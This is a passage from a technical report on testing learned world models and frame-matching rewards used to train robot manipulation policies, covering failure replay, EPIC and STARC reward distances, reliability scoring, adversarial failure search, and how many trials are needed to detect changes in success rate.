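A world model may move the arm correctly for every action and still show a missed grasp as a success. To detect this, the team replays recorded failures in the model, much as *VLAW* did, and has people judge the generated outcomes without seeing the recordings.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, show how much the result depends on the training data. They trained a world model on successes and near-successes, in which the robot almost completes the task but fails through a small error in position. For each new task they used roughly 50 of each. They then measured how often the outcome in the generated video matched the real one, using 50 recordings per task:

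| World model | LIBERO task 1 | LIBERO task 2 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Without near-success data | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| Without a built-in reward predictor | 68% | 70% | 80% |

If half of the recordings were failures, the version trained without near-successes did little better than a model that always showed success, which would score 50%. With 50 recordings on the real robot, the 95% intervals are about 79% to 96% for the full version and 40% to 67% without near-successes, so chance can't explain the drop. But removing near-successes also removed about half of the task's training data, which may account for part of the drop.

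The team should also replay successes, because a model that gives everything a low score will seem to detect failures well. Xu and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy, a released model that scores each predicted future for success. On LIBERO's Goal suite, it gave about 80% of the 484 failures a score above 0.5, even after further training on the official data. On the Long suite, it predicted failure for almost everything, giving scores above 0.5 to only 2.5% of failures and about 1% of successes.

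*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It tested 12 versions of world models with actions designed to fail, and the models showed between 13% and 87% of the failures as failures. The model with the best figure, WAN 2.1, completed only 58% of tasks with normal instructions, so part of its score may come from showing few successes of any kind. Further training of one small model, DreamDojo, on humanoid robot data raised its normal task completion from 14% to 92% but lowered the share of failures it showed as failures from 49% to 23%. *MiraBench* also assumes from simple physics that the altered actions would fail. Xu and colleagues used the same types of alteration, and most of their replays on the Goal suite succeeded. If *MiraBench*'s alterations were equally mild, some of the successes it counts as errors would be correct.

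The result also depends on who or what judges the videos. On a real cup-moving task, Xu and colleagues generated videos for 15 failing action sequences. Measured by feature distance, 13 of the videos were closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure, but at least two of three human judges saw success in only eight.

Like a frame-matching reward, a VLM judge can penalize successful rollouts when the arm's position differs from the expert's. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked a VLM whether a robot had closed a faucet. Its accuracy was 100% when it could compare against pictures of the finished task and 42% when it couldn't. But when the arm was in a very different position from the expert's, the judge recognized only 20% of successes. A team that used this judge to check a frame-matching reward could miss the reward's bias towards the logged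 arm position, because both would penalize the same successful rollouts.

World models can pass this kind of test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) trained one on data that included failures, and its predicted success rates for several policies differed from the real ones by an average of 2.4 percentage points. But matching a success rate is easier than predicting the outcome of each rollout. A model that mistakes ten failures for successes and ten successes for failures still gets the rate exactly right, but it would give GRPO the wrong reward for 20 rollouts.

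Recorded failures don't cover everything a policy may learn. In World-VLA-Loop's first round of training on a cube-pushing task, the policy learned to move in front of the cube because the world model didn't represent that movement accurately. The real-world success rate still rose from 27% to 40%. The researchers then added the policy's attempts to the world model's data and retrained the original policy, and the success rate reached 53%. Replaying new failures after each round would reveal such errors sooner.

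### Comparing reward functions directly

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) measure the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. A plain correlation is a poor measure of this distance because rewards that look different may lead to the same behavior. For example, one reward might give 1 for putting a cup on a shelf, while another might give 0.5 for grasping the cup, 0.5 for putting it on the shelf, and -0.5 for dropping it. If every attempt ends with the cup either on the shelf or dropped, both rewards give each attempt the same total.

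EPIC first removes differences of this kind. It replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching state s′ with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are random states and actions, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is

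D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. STARC also adjusts the rewards, then rescales them to the same size before measuring the distance between them. This distance gives an upper bound on how much true reward a policy could lose by optimizing the wrong reward function.

EPIC and STARC are both hard to apply to video. EPIC's adjustment needs rewards for random pairs of states, including impossible jumps, such as a cup moving across the room in one frame. A frame-matching reward also depends on which log the rollout started from and how much time has passed, so the state has to include both. STARC's adjustment requires the probability of each next state, which a video model only approximates. Computing the true reward requires object positions, so the comparison has to be run in a physics simulator, where it tests the reward formula but not the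 world model.

The distance can also be small when a reward makes rare but serious errors. In the earlier example with 2% false successes, the distance is only 0.19 if we treat each rollout as a single choice, yet the highest-scoring of 100 rollouts was usually a failure.

For GRPO, ranking complete rollouts from the same start does much of what the EPIC and STARC distances are meant to do. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the ranking, and neither does adding partial credit that totals the same in every rollout. The distances are therefore most useful in small simulated versions of a task, where a team can list the states.

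### Plotting reward against true success

During training, the team saves the policy at regular intervals and tests every checkpoint from the same set of starts. It plots three quantities: the reward in the world model, the share of generated videos that people judge successful, and the success rate in a physics simulator or on the real robot. If the reward rises but the generated videos show no more successes, the policy is matching the log more closely without completing the task more often. If the videos show more successes but the success rate in the simulator or on the robot doesn't rise, the world model is at fault.

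*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of how robots can learn rewards from people's preferences, gives an early example of a gap between reward and success. In one simulated task, an arm had to push two objects to a goal area while keeping them together. The reward was a network trained on a simulated person's 150 comparisons of videos. After 350 rounds of training, the policy earned a high reward but its true success rate was still near zero, so the fault lay in the learned reward and not in the optimization.

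This reward had looked fairly good in a test before training. Its rank correlation with the true reward averaged 0.38 over 100 videos, higher than for any of the listed rewards that used standard image features. But the test compared the scores of frames within each video, so it didn't check whether the reward ranked a good rollout above a bad one.

The study's other rewards, which are closer to frame matching, compared the robot's frames with an expert's using features from standard networks. None led to a success rate much above 10%. The same kind of comparison led to about 70% success when Tian and colleagues first trained the features on the simulated person's preferences. These policies started from scratch, so the results don't show how such rewards would affect a policy that already succeeds 87% of the time.

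The success rate in the plot has to be measured outside the world model, because success can be higher inside the model than outside it, as it was in PlayWorld and WoVR. *World-VLA-Loop* includes training curves for its two real-robot tasks, but it measured them inside the world model and used the robot only for the final results.

The plot should also separate the types of failure. When the policies from *CriticHack* ran on a real robot, the share of trials in which it opened the correct drawer rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the share in which it opened the wrong one rose from 8.3% to 24.2%.

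### Flagging unreliable predictions

Testing every checkpoint takes a lot of resources, so it helps to know which generated videos to distrust. *HaWMPO* uses a separate network for this. The network receives eight predicted frames, the actions that produced them, the current image and the first image of the rollout, and outputs a score H between 0 and 1 for how unreliable the prediction is.

To create training examples, the researchers replayed recorded actions in the world model and compared the result with the real frames. They measured similarity of image features, depth and motion, added a general score for image quality, and averaged the four. The trained network no longer needs the real frames, so it can score videos of new actions. Each chunk's reward then becomes

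R̂ = (1 − αH) · R

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

People labeled 50 clips, of which 18 contained clear errors. The network gave the bad clip a higher score than the good one in 94% of pairs. Ranking clips by low image quality alone put the bad clip higher in only 31% of pairs, which is worse than chance, so the clips with errors tended to have higher measured image quality. Three measures that compare the clip with real frames scored 89% to 91%. With so few clips, the network's lead over them could be due to chance.

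After 200 training steps, the method averaged 63.7% success on three LIBERO suites, compared with 60.9% without the reliability score and 48.7% before training. Adding the score raised success by 8.0 points on Spatial and 2.6 on Object but lowered it by 2.4 on Goal, where a stronger penalty worked better. The researchers found the best penalty for each suite by measuring true success, which a team without a simulator would have to do on a robot.

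With a frame-matching reward, which is never positive, this formula would raise an unreliable video's reward instead of lowering it. If R is −0.10, H is 0.5 and α is 1, the new reward is −0.05. Subtracting αH from the reward or excluding the rollout would avoid this.

The score can also miss errors such as a cup that wrongly rises with the gripper, because it was trained on measures of overall similarity to real frames. This error changes few pixels, and the cup may move smoothly. *HaWMPO* acknowledges that its training measures may not cover every kind of error.

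### Searching for bad outcomes on purpose

An action can have more than one outcome. If a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may or may not spill. A world model that generates one video may show only the good outcome, and sampling many videos until a bad one appears is slow.

Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for the bad outcome directly. Their method works with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video. For a fixed start and action, the noise determines the whole video. The team describes a failure in words, such as "the coffee beans spill", and asks a VLM judge whether the video shows it. The search then repeatedly adjusts the noise to raise

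log p(yes) − log p(no)

where the two probabilities are the judge's for each answer. A second term keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Without it, the search can produce strange videos of failures that the action wouldn't cause.

The researchers tested this on 100 recorded failures from six robot tasks. Ordinary sampling showed the failure in 54% of cases, and the search raised this to 94%. All 100 recordings were failures, so this test couldn't measure false alarms. In a separate test with a simple simulated car, where the researchers knew which failures were possible, the method rarely reported impossible ones.

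They also used the search to improve a policy. When the search found a failure for a demonstrated action sequence, they gave that demonstration a tenth of the usual weight in imitation training. The success rate on the real robot rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 trials per task.

The search can find only failures that the world model can generate. A driving model trained on data without collisions couldn't produce one even when steered towards it. Similarly, a robot model trained only on successful grasps might pass the test because it can't generate a failed one. Each video also takes several minutes, and the method doesn't apply directly to VLA-RFT's world model, which predicts tokens rather than refining noise.

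A team can test a frame-matching reward by searching over actions. It samples 4, 16 and then 100 action chunks from the same start, picks the one with the highest reward each time, and executes it in a simulator or, with suitable precautions, on the robot. If the chosen chunk succeeds less often as the sample grows, optimizing the reward more strongly is likely to reduce task success.

### How many trials are enough

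Small numbers of real trials say little about a success rate. If a policy succeeds *k* times in *n* trials, and p̂ = k/n, the Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Five successes in ten trials give an interval from about 24% to 76%.

Comparing two policies takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each policy needs about

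n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True success rates | Trials needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 86.6% and 60% | 40 |
| 67.5% and 80% | 190 |
| 86.6% and 80% | 500 |
| 86.6% and 91.1% | 760 |

The first row represents a hypothetical collapse from VLA-RFT's starting success rate, which a team could detect in an afternoon. Detecting a fall to 80% takes 500 trials per policy, or more than eight hours at one minute per trial. The difference in the last row is the size of VLA-RFT's reported gain. The difference in the second row matches HaWMPO's result on a real robot, where success rose from 67.5% to 80.0%. That test had only 40 trials per policy, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −7 to +32 points.

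In a simulator, testing both policies from identical starts can reduce the number of trials needed. If only 10% of starts have a different outcome under the two policies, about 180 starts are enough to detect the fall from 86.6% to 80%. The ranking test also takes fewer trials. It needs about 190 starts, with one success-failure pair from each, to distinguish a reward that prefers the success 60% of the time from one that guesses.

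Testing many checkpoints also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, ten independent comparisons at the 5% level still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A team can reduce this risk by repeating the test with new trials before it acts on a drop.

### What each test would miss on its own

| Test used alone | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|
| Ranking rollouts from the same start | After training, the policy hovers beside the cup, which the starting policy never did |
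| Checking the response to actions | The arm moves correctly in every video, but the cup rises after a missed grasp |
| Replaying real failures | The videos are right, but the reward prefers a near miss to a success by another route |
| EPIC or STARC distance | The reward formula is sound, but the world model feeds it false outcomes |
| Plotting reward against success | Success falls by five points, and 50 trials per checkpoint are too few to show it |
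| Flagging unreliable predictions | The video is smooth and matches the scene in everything except whether the gripper holds the cup |
| Searching for bad outcomes | The cup slips in reality, but the world model has never seen a slip |
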